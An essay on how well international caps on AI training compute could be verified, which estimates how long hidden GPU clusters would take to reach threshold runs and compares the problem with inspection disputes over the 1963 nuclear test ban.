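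The weakest-link rule also makes restraint fragile. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) states that the best reply in such a game is to match the lowest contribution anyone else makes. A developer that expects one rival to cheat therefore has little reason to hold back. The same could happen between governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the race would restart if one side defected. It argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because each side then loses more by abandoning it.

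Suppose that in nine years out of ten, each of ten developers complies with a probability of 99%. In the tenth year, a rumour of cheating or a promising new method lowers the probability to 50%. Average compliance is still about 94%, but the chance that all ten comply in a given year is 81%, much better than the 54% it would be if each developer independently complied 94% of the time. In the bad year, though, about five developers break the limit at once, and a regulator prepared for an occasional offender might be unable to cope.

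### Small violations and large ones

The main weakness of the arithmetic so far is that it treats every violation as equally dangerous. A run that exceeds a cap by 1% is very different from one that exceeds it a thousandfold. If enforcement cannot prevent cheating but can keep violations small, a limit may still achieve most of its purpose.

The MIRI draft would let a developer keep 16 H100s unregistered. If each ran at half of a nominal 10^15 operations a second, they would need about four years to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and nearly 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the time to 10^24 at 730 days, because it assumes a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Even 730 days would be longer than any previous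 training run, and somebody might well notice it.

A cheater could use more than 16 chips, however, so what matters is how many a developer could gather in one place without being found. Scher and colleagues think that finding a data centre with 10,000 H100s is probably fairly easy, that finding one with 1,000 is uncertain, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellites reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Its summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that governments could enforce a pause as long as a dangerous run needs more chips than that, although deliberate concealment might raise the threshold.

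| Hidden H100s, at half speed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 3 years |

The cap is therefore easy to break in secret, but secretly matching the largest runs of 2025 is much harder. This is a reason to set a cap well below the level that lawmakers fear. Under the MIRI draft, a cheater would have to exceed the limit 500-fold to match those runs, and MIRI did not consider the leading models dangerous in the relevant sense when it explained its choice of thresholds. Nobody knows where the danger begins, and MIRI calls its cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence.

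The total number of missing chips matters less than how many of them a cheater can use together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That is higher than Ireland's compliance rate, but the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips, because *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock at 20.2 million leading AI chips. If the missing chips were all H100s in one building, they could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, but such a building would be very easy to find. If they were split among 30 sites of 10,000 chips, a single site would need three years to reach the same total, though the developer could finish sooner if it managed to link the sites into a distributed run.

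### How long small violations stay harmless

Better training methods shorten all these times, just as they erode a fixed threshold. Suppose a cheater is willing to run hidden chips for one year. The number of years before such a run could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model of 2025 is

t = ln(C / H) / ln(r)

where C is 5 × 10^26, H is the number of FLOP the hidden chips perform in a year, and r is the yearly improvement in training efficiency.

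| Hidden H100s | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |

Rahman assumed the slowest rate for a world where a treaty restricts research. The other two rates are closer to what researchers have measured without a treaty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2× to 6× a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

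The fastest estimates probably overstate what a secret project could do. MIRI's figure of 60 measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that another model already has. They can often do this cheaply by training on the better model's output, but that isn't possible when no model has the capability yet.

Small projects may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that save more compute the larger the run is. For example, Ho reports the paper's finding that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a cheater with 16 chips would gain much less from such innovations than the leading companies have. But the paper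 extrapolates from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, and a small project could use better data too.

A cap on training would not by itself stop the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute developers had needed for a set of past algorithmic innovations. Restricting every researcher to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of those innovations. This is why Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute.

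Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the historical rate. Governments would have time to tighten the rules during a steady threefold improvement, but might not if a sevenfold one came suddenly.

Keeping violations small therefore gains time, but probably only a few years unless governments also slow the research. If there were 10,000 hidden chips and methods improved tenfold a year, it would gain very little.

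### What people would accept

How much violation is acceptable also depends on how much damage a violation would do. Suppose stricter monitoring costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance that somebody completes a forbidden run from 5% to 1%. The monitoring is worth the money if a forbidden run does more than $250 billion of damage on average. If the only danger is a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the monitoring is worth the money if a forbidden run has more than a 0.25% chance of causing it.

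Scher and colleagues put the danger far above that. They write that many experts see about a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI and regard that as unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. On this view, almost any amount of monitoring is justified. They would even allow countries to destroy a violator's computing infrastructure as a last resort.

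Their proposal would not make detection nearly certain, though, and they largely admit this. MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues also accept that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. So even people who fear extinction tolerate some violation, because they fear having no limit at all more.

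Others want limits mainly to slow a race. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such a plan can tolerate a secret project that stays well behind the work governments supervise, so the relevant measure is the time gained. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

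This position makes weaker demands on inspectors, but it depends on who is ahead. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states' incentives may be very sensitive to the gap in capability between the leader and its nearest rival. A government two years ahead can tolerate a small secret project abroad more easily than one two months ahead, but it also has more to lose by agreeing to stop.

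People who think the danger is overstated would accept much more violation and much less monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe from a forbidden run at one in 10,000 would reject the $10 billion scheme in the example above.

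The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also has drawbacks beyond the inspectors' salaries. They concede that it would give up useful AI, risk leaking secrets, hurt financial markets and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. Such a person may find a reporting law like California's sufficient, because when one developer fails to report, the public loses some information and little else.

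Better sensors could lower the cost of monitoring or the chance of missing a violation, but they would not settle this disagreement because they cannot measure how bad a violation would be.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific results, and that each inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

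A made-up example shows why seismologists could not have settled the matter. Suppose they recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 20% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. But whether 42% is enough depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how badly the cheater would suffer if caught, which the calculation doesn't measure.

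Both sides of the American debate over a nuclear test ban used technical arguments selectively. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Daley recounts that opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and the consequences of getting caught. The method was real, but the technical evidence did not determine how much proof either side should require.

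Daley expects the same dispute over training runs. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the limit was unverifiable. More inspections would reduce doubt about compliance but expose more secrets, and the inspected country might then restrict access, which would bring the doubt back. Daley would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond, since finding an illegal run after its developer has copied the model would be too late.

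The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons.

A treaty on AI could follow the same course and forbid only runs that need more than about 10,000 chips, which governments can probably find. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version that would register data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, though they warn that a delay would give states time to hide chips. A partial ban would be much easier to verify than the MIRI draft. But the smaller runs it left legal would produce more capable models every year, whereas the 150-kiloton limit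 set in 1974 still allows only the same size of explosion.
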